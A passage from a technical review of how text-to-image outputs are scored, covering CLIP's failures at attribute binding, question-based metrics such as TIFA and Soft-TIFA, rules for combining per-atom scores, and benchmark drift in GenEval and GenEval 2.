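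The second lemma adds colour. Since changing an attribute should move the vector only a little, Kang and colleagues write a white mug as

i(white mug) = (1 − δ) · m + p · w

where w is the text vector for "white" and δ is small. The weight p depends only on δ and the angle between m and w. They consider objects that are equally associated with each colour, so "white" has the same weight p for the kettle as for the mug, and "black", with text vector b, has the same weight q for both. Adding the two coloured objects gives

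i(white mug, black kettle) ∝ (1 − δ)(m + k) + p · w + q · b

If an image's embedding is a sum of one term for each object and attribute, a picture of a black mug and a white kettle has the same embedding as a picture of a white mug and a black kettle, because both contain the same four terms. Nothing computed from that embedding can then recover which object was white.

The other two proofs use the same superposition. For spatial relations, Kang and colleagues construct three pictures for which two similarities should both be positive but have opposite signs. For negation, they find that the embedding of "not a mug" must point exactly opposite to that of "a mug". It is then closer to "a kettle" than to "not a kettle", although both negated phrases are true of most pictures.

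### What the proof assumes

Kang and colleagues' reason for treating the sum S as near zero is insufficient. Random vectors in many dimensions do point in all directions, but this makes their average near zero, not their sum. The sum of M independent random unit vectors typically has length √M, so 100 objects give a length of about 10, while 2m + 2k has a length of only 2.8. In that case S dominates the expression, and the best v points mostly away from the other objects. The sum does vanish if the vectors are spaced perfectly evenly around the sphere, an arrangement Kang and colleagues use in their negation proof.

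The content condition requires only that present objects outrank absent ones, and many vectors satisfy it. A deeper problem is that the first lemma keeps only the one that maximises a particular sum. Lo restates the content and binding conditions as inequalities and shows that some assignment of vectors meets both if the space has at least two dimensions for each object in a scene. With 512 dimensions, that allows scenes of up to 256 objects. The result doesn't cover spatial relations or negation, but it means that any proof that binding is impossible must rely on a further assumption.

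The most important further assumption in Kang and colleagues' proof is that a colour adds the same vector to every object. They tested this by adding random noise to each vector, and the swapped pictures still had a cosine similarity of about 1. But random noise does not vary systematically with which colour goes with which object. If a difference did, a later scoring step could amplify it, even if it were small.

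### Linear probes and a linear repair

Koishigarina and colleagues tested whether such a difference exists, using computer-rendered scenes with two objects. The scenes in CLEVR contain coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders, and those in PUG:SPAR and PUG:SPARE contain coloured animals. CLIP chose the right caption over one with the colours swapped 56% of the time on CLEVR, 51% on PUG:SPAR and 50% on PUG:SPARE.

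They then trained linear probes on each encoder separately, without using the cosine. A probe takes a frozen CLIP vector, computes a weighted sum of its entries for each possible colour, and picks the colour with the highest sum. Each kind of object had its own probe, so the probe for cubes had to pick the cube's colour and not the sphere's. On object combinations absent from training, the CLEVR probes were right 96% of the time using only the image vector and 100% using only the text vector. Guessing among the eight colours would be right about 12% of the time.

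Control encoders were trained to detect the colours in a scene without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for text. A high score for text therefore isn't strong evidence by itself, but the gap from the control is large for images. The signal is weaker in crowded scenes, with accuracy for images falling from about 90% with two objects to around 60% with ten.

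So each encoder records the pairing, but the dot product between them hardly uses it. A small example shows how this can happen. Let mug = +1, kettle = −1, white = +1 and black = −1. If the right scene has a white mug and a black kettle, adding the four values gives 0 for both it and the scene with the colours swapped. Multiplying each object by its colour before adding gives (+1)(+1) + (−1)(−1) = 2 for the right scene and −2 for the swapped one. Suppose the image encoder stores this number in the seventh entry of its embedding and the text encoder stores it in the twelfth. The dot product only multiplies entries in the same position, so it never multiplies these two numbers together.

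A matrix that moves the twelfth entry to the seventh would fix this. Koishigarina and colleagues trained such a matrix A, leaving both encoders unchanged, so that the score becomes

i(x) · A t(c)

Training started from the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and used captions with swapped attributes as negative examples. Accuracy on new combinations rose from 50% to 94% on PUG:SPARE and from CLIP's 58% to 95% on CLEVR. On CLEVR, it also reached 95% without deliberately swapped captions. CLEVR has only 192 combinations, so an ordinary batch probably contained many swaps by accident, which fits Lo's account of the loss.

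The gains on photographs were smaller. Accuracy on SugarCrepe's swaps rose from 62% to 74%, almost the same as NegCLIP's 75%. However, when CLIP had to name the main object in ImageNet photographs without further training, its accuracy fell from 56% to 46%.

### Do the two results conflict?

Kang and colleagues' proof assumes that colours add linearly, which is not quite true in CLIP. If two captions with swapped colours had identical vectors, multiplying both by a matrix A would leave them identical, so no choice of A could tell them apart.

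Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, tested the two steps of the argument separately. The superposition step is fairly accurate. Sums of object vectors explained 75% to 84% of the variation in CLIP's image vectors for PUG:SPARE, depending on whether the objects' positions were taken into account. They then subtracted the average contribution of each separate feature, such as "red" or "lion". Probe accuracy fell from 94% to 5% for single features, but only from 96% to 85% for whole objects, such as "red lion". The vector for a coloured object therefore has a part that depends on the combination, and the proof doesn't apply to the linear map because the map uses that part.

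Kang and colleagues concluded that retraining, fine-tuning or re-projecting CLIP's vectors would not repair them, but the matrix A is a re-projection, and it repaired binding in these scenes. Their supporting experiments measured spatial relations rather than binding. On What'sUp, a test with four possible arrangements, where guessing scores 25%, a fine-tuned CLIP scored 25.5% and a small network that took both vectors as input scored 25.4%.

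Training Koishigarina and colleagues' map on swapped attributes also left its accuracy on What'sUp unchanged at 31%. Training it on spatial examples raised that accuracy to 54%, and raised accuracy on two other spatial tests from 47% to 64% and from 47% to 55%. The spatial examples came from one half of each data set and the test examples from the other half, so the map may have learned some peculiarities of the data. Even so, the failure on spatial relations was at least partly due to a lack of suitable training.

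More seriously, the repair fails on coloured objects missing from the map's training scenes. The earlier scenes contained only coloured objects that had appeared in training, though alongside different objects. In a version of CLEVR that leaves certain coloured objects, such as brown cubes, out of the training scenes, the map scored only 1.29%. Uselis and colleagues found a likely reason. They trained networks to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a list of its objects' features. For objects missing from training, even the largest networks mostly failed to predict vectors with the right pairing, as would happen if CLIP stored many combinations separately.

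Experiments on scenes far simpler than photographs give direct evidence that separate encoders can learn which object has which attribute. Uselis and colleagues trained new pairs of encoders on symbolic scenes, and the encoders bound unseen combinations almost perfectly once the training data covered enough of the possible objects. With 400 possible objects, training had to include about half of them, and with 2,500 or more, about 30%. The successful encoders combined features approximately by multiplication, as in the mug example. The outlook is worse for existing CLIP models, because a reward model has to judge prompts for new combinations, such as purple kettles and transparent cats, and the linear map is least reliable on those.

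Some of the text encoder's information about pairing may also be quite shallow. *TIE* (2026) found that the cosine between attribute and object embeddings did not reliably separate related pairs from unrelated ones. Attention in the encoder's first layer did much better. In one CLIP encoder, a randomly chosen related pair had a higher attention score than an unrelated one 98% of the time. Removing the effect of the distance between the words lowered that to 65%, so most of the signal came from adjectives being next to their nouns.

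### Dense similarity maps

The single summary vector discards information that other parts of the image encoder still hold. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a representation reveals about which combinations of features are present in a scene. The summary vector contained less than half of this information, while the vectors for individual image patches contained almost all of it. The result for the summary vector comes from DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions, so it may not carry over exactly to CLIP.

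Kang and colleagues' own remedy uses the patches. Their dense cosine similarity map is a table of cosines with a row for each of up to 30 text tokens and a column for each of the 196 patches, plus one for the summary. If the rows for "white" and "mugs" are similar, the two words probably refer to the same region. A small convolutional network, which detects patterns in grids, computes a score from the table alone, without the picture or the text. Kang and colleagues trained this network on about 20,000 examples and kept CLIP frozen.

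Words such as "above" and "left of" don't correspond to any patch, so their rows contain little useful information. Kang and colleagues replace each of these rows with a fixed random pattern that labels the relation. Without the labels, accuracy on What'sUp fell from 62.6% to 48.6% in the version trained on synthetic scenes.

The version trained on photographs gave the following results, in percent correct.

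| Test | Guessing | CLIP | NegCLIP | Dense map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-bind (attributes) | 25.0 | 20.2 | 21.8 | 39.9 |
| Natural Colors (attributes) | 50.0 | 63.1 | 79.2 | 95.7 |
| ARO attribution (attributes) | 50.0 | 61.8 | 72.4 | 68.1 |
| What'sUp (spatial) | 25.0 | 30.5 | 33.2 | 63.7 |
| COCO (spatial) | 50.0 | 48.9 | 46.1 | 72.4 |
| NegBench COCO (negation) | 25.0 | 41.5 | 31.4 | 48.6 |

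The gains on spatial tests are the most convincing, since the map preserves each patch's position, which the summary vector doesn't do explicitly. Results on binding are still uneven. Accuracy on simple coloured shapes is still poor at 39.9%, and NegCLIP did better on ARO, where the false captions resemble NegCLIP's training examples.

The method also depends heavily on implementation details. Replacing the convolutional network with a small transformer lowered its What'sUp score to 29.4%. The labels treat "in front of" as a synonym of "below" because the patches form a flat grid. A mug in front of a kettle and a mug on a shelf beneath it would therefore count as the same relation. On SugarCrepe's object swaps, which have longer and more varied sentences, a version that used a language model to find relation words and simplify captions scored 63.8%, only slightly above CLIP's 60.2%.

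### When extra detail lowers the score

A picture can have every colour in the right place and still lose CLIPScore for a different reason. A short prompt leaves most of the picture open, and anything the generator adds, such as steam, a window or the grain of the table, also affects the image vector. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, describe the effect in terms of information. They split the information in a picture v into the part it shares with the text t, written I(v;t), and the rest, I(v|t). They then approximate CLIP's score as

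CLIP(v, t) ≈ I(v;t) / √( I(t) · ( I(v;t) + I(v|t) ) )

Suppose a prompt has 10 units of information and two pictures both express all of it, but one adds 10 units of detail and the other adds 30. The formula gives 10/√(10 · 20) = 0.71 for the plainer picture and 10/√(10 · 40) = 0.50 for the more detailed one. The formula is an analogy for how cosines behave, and Ba and colleagues don't derive it from CLIP's loss, but it predicts the direction of the effect.

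The test used 800 short prompts, which a language model expanded with details of style, lighting and texture. Six image generators produced pictures from both versions. For all six, the pictures from expanded prompts had lower CLIP scores. With Stable Diffusion XL, the score fell from 0.367 to 0.338. Scores also fell, sometimes only slightly, on BLIP, another model trained to match pictures with text, and on three existing reward models built on CLIP or BLIP and trained on human preferences. A separate model that rates only visual appeal gave higher scores to the detailed pictures every time.

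The expanded prompts are unlikely to have led the generators away from the original request often enough to justify most of the drop in scores. Ba and colleagues filtered out expansions that changed the subject, and in a larger collection that they built in a similar way, experts judged that 95% of a sample of 1,000 pictures met the requirements. Drift could still account for some of the smaller drops.

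Their alternative is the Image-Contained-Text (ICT) score, which is meant to measure how much of the prompt the picture contains, I(v;t)/I(t). In the example above, both pictures would get 1. Information of this kind is hard to measure directly, so Ba and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP to predict labels that they constructed from groups of three pictures. Two came from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of human choices between generated pictures, and the third came from an expanded version of the same prompt. The third picture always gets a label of 1. The preferred Pick-a-Pic picture gets

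min( CLIP(v, t) / θ, 1 )

where θ is a threshold above which more similarity earns nothing. If θ were 0.30, a picture with a CLIP score of 0.24 would get 0.8, and pictures with 0.31 and 0.36 would both get 1. The rejected picture's label follows the same formula but can't exceed the preferred one's. Unrelated prompts get a label of 0.

In tests, ICT ranked the three pictures correctly 87.6% of the time on average, compared with 79.0% for PickScore, a reward model trained on Pick-a-Pic. But ICT's lead comes entirely from comparisons with the third picture, where it scored 100%. A newer generator produced that picture, and Ba and colleagues ranked it best by construction, not based on human choices. A companion model that never receives the prompt also scored 100% on these comparisons, so a model can get them right just by recognising the look of the newer pictures. On the pairs that people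 had judged, ICT was right 64.7% of the time, about the same as plain CLIP at 64.3% and well below PickScore's 74.8%.

With the threshold, bare pictures no longer get higher labels once the prompt is covered, but the labels still depend on CLIP for everything else. If a Pick-a-Pic picture has black mugs and a white kettle, CLIP gives it nearly the same similarity as a correct picture, and ICT learns to give it nearly the same score.

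## How can a prompt be checked piece by piece, and how should the pieces be combined?

CLIPScore compares one summary of the picture with one summary of the prompt. A scorer can instead check each atom of the prompt separately, using an object detector or questions to a VLM, and then combine the results. Some rules for combining them let a picture with one glaring mistake score higher than a picture with none.

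### Finding the objects with a detector

The original GenEval benchmark relies on an object detector. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, used 553 template prompts of the kind "a photo of a white cup and a black suitcase" and had each generator draw four pictures per prompt. Their program checks a picture in up to four steps:

1. A detection network called Mask2Former returns a box, an outline and a confidence for each object it finds. Every kind of object in the prompt must turn up with a confidence above 0.3.
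2. If the prompt gives a number, the count of detections must equal it. The confidence threshold rises to 0.9 here, because the network reports too many weak detections when a picture contains several objects of one kind.
3. If the prompt gives a colour, the program crops the picture to the object's box, paints everything outside the outline grey, and has CLIP choose among captions such as "a photo of a white cup" and "a photo of a red cup".
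4. If the prompt gives a position, the program compares the centres of the two boxes. For "left of", one centre must lie to the left of the other by a minimum distance that grows with the size of the boxes.

A picture passes only if it passes every check that applies to its prompt.

The colour step avoids CLIP's weakness at attribute binding because the cropped picture contains only one object. Ghosh and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, to measure how much this helps. On prompts with two coloured objects, agreement with human annotators was 0.01 when CLIP received the whole picture, 0.33 when it received the crop, and 0.49 when the background was also grey. Agreement between two human annotators was 0.65.

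However, plain CLIPScore reached 0.47 on the same pictures, with a larger CLIP model and a pass mark tuned for the task. Many of the failures were probably missing objects, which similarity can detect, rather than swapped colours. Stable Diffusion 2.1, one of the generators tested, drew both objects in only 51% of its pictures for two-object prompts.

The detector also restricts what a prompt can contain. Mask2Former learned 80 kinds of object from COCO, a collection of labelled photographs, and a kettle isn't one of them. GenEval's only positions are left, right, above and below, so it can't check "two white mugs in front of a black kettle". The colour check can be wrong for objects with holes, because the outline may include whatever shows through. Kamath and colleagues point out that a correct picture of a suitcase under a table would probably fail, since the two boxes overlap heavily.

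Newer detectors remove some of these limits. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) redraws or edits a picture until it passes a list of checks. It finds objects with SAM 3, a network that accepts any text description, and estimates how far away each object is. It confirms that the mugs are in front of the kettle only if their average depth is nearer by roughly 17 to 21 steps on a 255-step scale, depending on how the objects overlap and how close together they are. Each check returns "satisfied", "uncertain" or "violated".

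### Questions written by a language model

*TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaced the fixed checks with questions. A language model, GPT-3, lists the elements of a prompt and writes two questions about each, one that should be answered "yes" and one that should be answered with the element itself. For the word "two" in the mug prompt, these might be "Are there two mugs?" and "How many mugs are there?", with a few numbers to choose from.

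GPT-3 writes some bad questions. For a prompt about a wet dog on a beach next to the ocean, it asked "What type of place is this?" twice, once with the answer "beach" and once with "ocean". TIFA therefore has a second language model answer each question from the prompt alone. It keeps a question only if this model picks the expected answer from the choices and gives a similar answer without them. When people checked 1,000 of the remaining questions, they found only seven unreasonable ones.

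A visual question-answering model then answers the questions from the picture. If aᵢ is the expected answer to question i and âᵢ is the model's answer, the score is the share it gets right:

TIFA = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[ âᵢ = aᵢ ]

The bracket equals 1 when the answers match and 0 otherwise. Questions can cover materials, activities, weather and other things that GenEval's detector can't, and Hu and colleagues wrote 25,829 of them for 4,081 prompts. But the score is still an average, so a picture with black mugs and a white kettle fails four of the twelve questions about the mug prompt and still gets 0.67. The score also ignores the model's confidence, so an answer only slightly more probable than the alternatives counts as much as one that is nearly certain.

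Questions about missing objects cause another problem. If the picture has no kettle, "Is the kettle black?" has no sensible answer, but a model may answer yes because the question presupposes a kettle. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (2023) deals with this by recording which questions depend on which. A language model breaks the prompt into atomic statements, each about an entity, an attribute, a relationship or the picture as a whole, then links each statement to any others it requires to be true. In the mug prompt, "two" and "white" depend on the picture containing mugs, "black" on it containing a kettle, and "in front of" on both.

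If the kettle is missing but the model wrongly outputs yes for the questions about its colour and position, scoring the six questions independently gives the picture five out of six. A scorer that uses the links between questions can also count "black" and "in front of" as failed, which lowers the score to three out of six.

The graph helps only if it includes every requirement, because a picture isn't penalized for violating one that was left out. Language models often leave some out. Mun and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to compare EPIC's lists of checks with the original prompts. The lists were complete for 97.6% of GenEval 2's template prompts, but for only 73.5% of the 200 prompts in DrawBench, an older and more varied collection. The omissions on DrawBench mostly involved pose, style, overall composition and who does what to whom. Using GPT-5.6 Sol to write the lists raised the DrawBench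 figure to 82.0%, but the same model also judged whether those lists were complete.

### One question for the whole prompt

Lin's VQAScore avoids this problem by putting the whole prompt into a single question. For a picture x and prompt c, a VLM computes

VQAScore(x, c) = P( "Yes" | x, "Does this image show c? Answer in one word, Yes or No." )

A VLM produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next word, so the probability of "Yes" can be read as the score without generating any text. The score is soft, so 0.6 and 0.99 count differently even though both favour "Yes". No requirement can go missing from the question, but the VLM has to weigh all the atoms internally. One wrong atom out of ten may not lower the probability enough, and the score doesn't identify which atom is wrong.

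Kamath and colleagues combined the two approaches in Soft-TIFA. It asks one question per atom, as a stricter TIFA would, and records the probability pᵢ that the VLM gives to the correct answer. The N probabilities are then averaged in one of two ways:

Soft-TIFA (arithmetic) = ( p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N ) / N

Soft-TIFA (geometric) = ( p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N )^(1/N)

GenEval 2 builds its prompts from templates, so the same templates can produce questions that are certain to cover every atom. Freely written prompts would still need a language model to split them into atoms.

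### Combining six answers

Suppose a VLM scores two pictures against the six atoms of the mug prompt. It gives picture A 0.95 on each of five atoms but only 0.10 on "black", because the kettle is white. It gives picture B 0.80 on every atom, so nothing is clearly wrong. The table compares averaging with three other rules for combining these scores. *Constraint-Based Visual Generation* (Marra, Giannini and colleagues, 2018) lists those three rules as versions of AND in fuzzy logic, where a statement can be partly true.

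| Rule | Formula for six atoms | Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (p₁ + … + p₆) / 6 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Geometric mean | (p₁ · … · p₆)^(1/6) | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Product | p₁ · … · p₆ | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Minimum | min(p₁, …, p₆) | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, p₁ + … + p₆ − 5) | 0 | 0 |

The picture with the white kettle ranks slightly ahead by the arithmetic mean but well behind by the geometric mean, which penalizes a low value more heavily. Raising the probability for A's kettle from 0.10 to 0.20 would increase the arithmetic mean by 0.017, the same as an equal improvement in any other atom, but would increase the geometric mean from 0.65 to 0.73.

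For a given prompt, the number of atoms is fixed and the geometric mean is a root of the product, so the two rank pictures in the same order. Best-of-n selection therefore picks the same picture with either. They can rank pictures differently when the prompts have different numbers of atoms. If every atom has a probability of 0.95, the geometric mean is 0.95 however many atoms there are, but the product is 0.86 for three atoms and 0.60 for ten. The product estimates the chance that the whole picture is right, assuming that the VLM's probabilities are accurate and that errors in different atoms are independent.

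The other two rules give bounds that hold however the errors are related: the chance that all the atoms are right lies between the Łukasiewicz value and the minimum. For picture B, that range is 0 to 0.80, so the estimate depends heavily on assuming independence. If the VLM's uncertainty about the atoms has a single cause, such as poor lighting, the true figure could be near the top of that range.

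The minimum is strict, but it ignores every atom except the worst. A picture with all six atoms at 0.10 gets the same score as picture A, although A is much closer to being right. The minimum is also very sensitive to the judge's mistakes, because wrongly marking down one atom is enough to give a correct picture a low score. If a judge is right about each atom 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it makes at least one mistake on 26% of ten-atom pictures.

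EPIC has this difficulty because it normally accepts a picture only if every check is marked "satisfied". Mun and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol review 1,000 checks. About 92% of the conditions that EPIC had marked as satisfied were in fact met, but EPIC had confirmed only 62% of the conditions that the pictures met. The rule has two exceptions. A VLM can overrule some kinds of failure if they persist, but never a failed count. If EPIC runs out of attempts, it keeps the picture with the most satisfied counts and breaks ties by spatial relations, then by other types of check.

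The geometric mean penalizes failures less, sometimes too little. Suppose a VLM gives one atom 0.001 and all the others 0.99. A person would reject the picture whether the prompt had six atoms or ten, and the product is about 0.001 in both cases. The geometric mean, however, is 0.31 for six atoms and 0.50 for ten. As with pixel error, one decisive mistake counts for less when there are more parts to average.

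In training, Marra and colleagues use the negative logarithm of the product, which is the sum −log p₁ − … − log p_N. The slope of each term is −1/pᵢ, so an atom at 0.10 influences the generator about ten times as strongly as one at 0.95. An all-or-nothing score has no such slope, which is one reason the FlowFree model learned so little from it.

### GenEval 2

GenEval 2 has 800 prompts, with 100 at each length from three to ten atoms. They use 40 kinds of object, half of them from outside COCO, 18 attributes (colours, materials and patterns), nine relations, and counts from two to seven. The prompts range from "two metal toys" to "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants".

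Kamath and colleagues tested eight generators, six of them also with prompts expanded by a language model. For half of the benchmark, one annotator per picture marked which atoms the picture got right. Qwen-Image scored highest, with 85.3% of atoms and 35.8% of prompts correct, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash Image with 84.4% and 32.3%. Each figure is based on about 400 pictures and has a margin of error of nearly five points, so the order of the top two could easily be due to chance.

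The earlier estimate of about 38% for independent atoms is the average over the eight lengths:

( 0.853³ + 0.853⁴ + … + 0.853¹⁰ ) / 8 ≈ 0.38

The terms fall from 62% for three atoms to 20% for ten. The same calculation gives 15% for the open model Bagel without expanded prompts, where annotators found 16.0%, and 36% for Gemini, where they found 32.3%.

The match is worse for individual prompt lengths. On the longest prompts, the four best generators averaged close to zero, where independence would predict 10% or slightly more. Longer prompts probably contain more of the atoms that generators get wrong most often, which are relations, verbs and counts. A short prompt such as "Two metal toys" contains no relation.

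Kamath and colleagues then used AUROC to compare automatic scores with the human labels for whole prompts. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct picture scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing would give 50%. All the methods in the table used the same VLM, Qwen3-VL.

| Method | All prompts (%) | Original only (%) | Expanded only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-TIFA, geometric | 94.5 | 94.2 | 94.4 |
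| Soft-TIFA, arithmetic | 93.0 | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| VQAScore | 92.4 | 93.5 | 90.5 |
| TIFA | 91.6 | 91.2 | 91.2 |

The geometric mean did best on both sets, but it beat the arithmetic mean by only 1.5 points overall. On the original prompts, VQAScore, which uses a single question, did better than the arithmetic mean over many questions.

These figures are weaker evidence about best-of-n selection than they seem, because AUROC compares pictures from different prompts, while a reward model has to rank several pictures of the same prompt. Correct pictures come mostly from short prompts, so a score can get a higher AUROC simply by being lower for long ones. Kamath and colleagues also designed Soft-TIFA for this benchmark, so its lead needs confirming on prompts that don't come from templates.

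### Judges that fall behind the generators

When GenEval came out in 2023, it agreed with human annotators on 83% of pictures, compared with 88% agreement between two annotators. Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight generators released from 2022 to 2025. They collected 23,226 annotations, with three people judging each picture, and used the majority judgment.

| Generator | GenEval score (%) | Human score (%) |
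|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

The gap grew from about three points for the oldest generators to 17.7 for Gemini. The true error rate must be at least as high, because any wrong picture that GenEval passed would have offset a correct one that it failed. GenEval also ranked Gemini behind both Qwen-Image and Bagel, whereas people ranked it first. Papers often report gains of two or three points on this benchmark, which is much less than the error.

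Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. The generators changed but GenEval's judges, Mask2Former and CLIP, did not. In COCO's photographs, for example, a dining table usually appears from above with chairs or people around it. When Bagel generated a dining table that looked different, the detector labelled it a bench and the picture failed GenEval's check.

The drift also hid that the test had become too easy. With expanded prompts, human judges scored the four best generators between 94.8% and 96.7%, which makes them hard to tell apart.

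Mun and colleagues found the same kind of error in 2026. GenEval had marked 227 of EPIC's pictures as wrong, but GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of them (83.7%) satisfied the prompt. These included all 19 failed pictures whose prompts asked only for one or two objects to be present. Accepting the 190 would raise EPIC's share of correct pictures from about 90% to 98%. The audit covered only failed pictures, so it can't show how many wrong ones GenEval passed, and its judge was another AI model rather than a person.

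In 2023, Hu and colleagues expected TIFA to become more reliable as the models behind it improved, which requires users to keep replacing the judge model. To see what happens if they don't, Kamath and colleagues scored the eight generators with three VLMs released between August 2024 and September 2025. With VQAScore, each VLM's scores agreed well with human judgments for generators released before it, and progressively less for newer ones. Newer generators may also make subtler mistakes, but that alone wouldn't explain why the decline began later for newer VLMs.

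Soft-TIFA with the geometric mean declined less. Kamath and colleagues suggest that simple questions about one atom are less affected by changes in how pictures look, but they didn't test this explanation. They warn that Soft-TIFA could also drift over a longer period, and they advise against using closed models such as GPT-4o as judges because their owners can change or withdraw them.

### Scores on GenEval 2 since 2025

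The human scores above are for generators from 2025 or earlier. Later papers report much higher scores, but they use the geometric version of Soft-TIFA rather than human judges. "Direct" in the table means the generator produced one image per prompt with no further correction.

| System | Soft-TIFA, geometric (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512, direct | 29.0 |
| FLUX.2-Klein-9B, direct | 34.2 |
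| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, direct | 44.6 |
| Nano Banana 2, direct | 63.4 |
| EPIC, using FLUX.2-Klein-9B | 71.5 |
| GenRevisit, using Qwen-Image-2512 | 84.3 |

The highest score comes from GenRevisit, which Wang, Zhao and colleagues published in October 2026 in *Look Back to Move Forward*. In this agentic system, a VLM plans several steps and uses other models as tools. The planner can generate a new picture or edit any earlier one, up to five pictures per prompt, and it needed 2.62 on average. After each picture, another VLM answers one question per atom, and the planner uses the answers to decide what to fix. The system submits the picture with the highest geometric mean.

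Soft-TIFA gives a picture partial credit even when one atom is wrong, whereas the human prompt-level score gives it nothing, so a Soft-TIFA score of 84.3 doesn't mean that 84.3% of prompts came out right. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image without expanded prompts, Soft-TIFA was 44.6 and the human score was 31.0. Soft-TIFA was higher than the human score for all eight generators, but the gap ranged from 2.7 to 13.6 points, so no fixed correction would convert one into the other. The arithmetic version was much closer to the share of atoms that humans judged correct, at 82.8 against 84.4 for Gemini.

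The VLM that guides GenRevisit's edits and picks the final picture also produces its reported score. When Wang and colleagues ran the benchmark's official evaluator on the same pictures, the average was nearly identical, which confirms the arithmetic but isn't an independent check. If the VLM wrongly accepts some kinds of mistake, nothing prompts GenRevisit to fix them, and the benchmark doesn't count them either. Some of the improvement must still be real, since the planner can detect and correct missing objects or wrong counts, but without human labels nobody knows how much.

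EPIC is less exposed to this problem because most of its checks use detectors and other specialised models rather than the VLM that computes Soft-TIFA. When Mun and colleagues had a VLM do all the checking, EPIC's score fell from 71.5 to 63.7. The VLM version also used fewer than half as many image generations and edits per prompt, so it was probably accepting faulty images too early.

Even the same generator can get different scores in different papers. Wang and colleagues list Qwen-Image-2512 at 29.0, while *UniEvo-VL* (Wu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) lists it at 32.6 and reports raising that to 35.5 by training the generator on criticism of its own pictures. This 2.9-point gain is smaller than the 3.6-point gap between the two papers' scores for the original model, so differences of this size are informative only within one paper.

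Large gains on template prompts may also be less noticeable on other prompts. Mun and colleagues showed 25 volunteers pairs of pictures for the 200 DrawBench prompts without saying which system made them. The volunteers preferred EPIC's picture to one from a single direct attempt for prompt-following 54.1% of the time, with ties counted as half. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, even though EPIC had more than doubled the same generator's score on GenEval 2.

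## Do question-based metrics judge better than similarity when tested?

TIFA and several later question-based metrics beat CLIPScore in the tests published with them. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon, Jahara and colleagues, 2024) introduced a different kind of test and found that CLIPScore did about as well as most of these metrics with a tiny fraction of the compute. In later tests, question-based metrics mostly do better than similarity metrics, as long as a recent VLM answers the questions.

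### How researchers test a metric

Researchers usually test a metric by measuring how closely its scores correlate with people's ratings of how well each picture fits its prompt. Spearman's correlation compares only how the scores and ratings rank the pictures. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

A metric can achieve a high correlation, or a high pairwise accuracy (the share of pairs in which it gives the better picture the higher score), mostly from easy cases. Suppose nine pairs in ten set a correct picture against one with no kettle, and the tenth sets it against one with the colours swapped. A metric that detects only missing objects, and scores the other pairs at random, gets 95% of the pairs right on average. *CROC* (Leiter, Asano and colleagues, 2025) found that CLIPScore gave the matching picture the higher score about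 83% of the time when the alternative had the subject in an unusual setting, such as a sheep in a city instead of a field, but about 73% of the time when the alternative differed in a single property, such as a colour.

Averaging can hide even more. In *LOVE* (2025), a test of generated videos, scores from the VLM Qwen2-VL correlated at 0.56 with human ratings of how well individual videos matched their prompts. The correlation rose to 0.93 after averaging over each generator's videos. A judge can therefore be good at ranking generators but much worse at picking the best of ten outputs from one of them.

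Correlation and pairwise accuracy can also disagree about which metric is better. *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected both ratings of single pictures and choices between two pictures. The table gives results for its prompts on specific skills, with the judge model in brackets. Gecko, the paper's own metric, writes a question for each word that describes something visible, filters out questions that don't follow from the prompt, and computes its score from the judge's probabilities.

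| Metric | Correlation with ratings | Pairwise accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.18 | 67.2 |
| TIFA (PaLI) | 0.32 | 53.2 |
| Davidsonian Scene Graph (PaLI) | 0.45 | 58.1 |
| Gecko (PaLI) | 0.52 | 74.6 |
| VQAScore (Gemini Flash) | 0.57 | 76.5 |
| Gecko (Gemini Flash) | 0.59 | 78.8 |

CLIPScore comes last on correlation but beats TIFA and Davidsonian Scene Graph in pairwise comparisons. One likely reason is that those two metrics count right answers, so they often give both pictures in a pair the same score. The pairwise result is more relevant for best-of-n selection.

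A metric can raise its AUROC by scoring harder prompts lower, and plain agreement with pass-or-fail labels depends on how many pictures pass. If two thirds of the pictures are wrong, a judge that rejects everything matches the human labels two thirds of the time. *KnowVis* (2026) therefore reports precision, the share of pictures rejected by the judge that people also rejected, and recall, the share of pictures rejected by people that the judge also rejected.

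All of these tests treat human labels as correct, but people disagree and make mistakes. Wiles and colleagues found that human ratings of single pictures predicted which of two pictures people would choose only about 70% of the time. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports correcting the labels in existing tests of VLM judges by hand before using them, because they contained so many errors.

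### Ordering pictures by their errors

Saxon and colleagues counted errors instead of using ratings. Their collection, T2IScoreScore, has about 2,800 pictures in 165 semantic error graphs, each built around one prompt. Pictures with the same errors form a node, and arrows lead from each node to nodes with additional errors.

One prompt describes a boy in a green shirt posing with fruit. The first node holds correct pictures. One arrow leads from it to pictures without fruit and another to pictures with a blue shirt, and both of these nodes lead to pictures with both errors. People may disagree about whether missing fruit is worse than a blue shirt, so the test never compares those two nodes. It only compares nodes along paths where errors accumulate.

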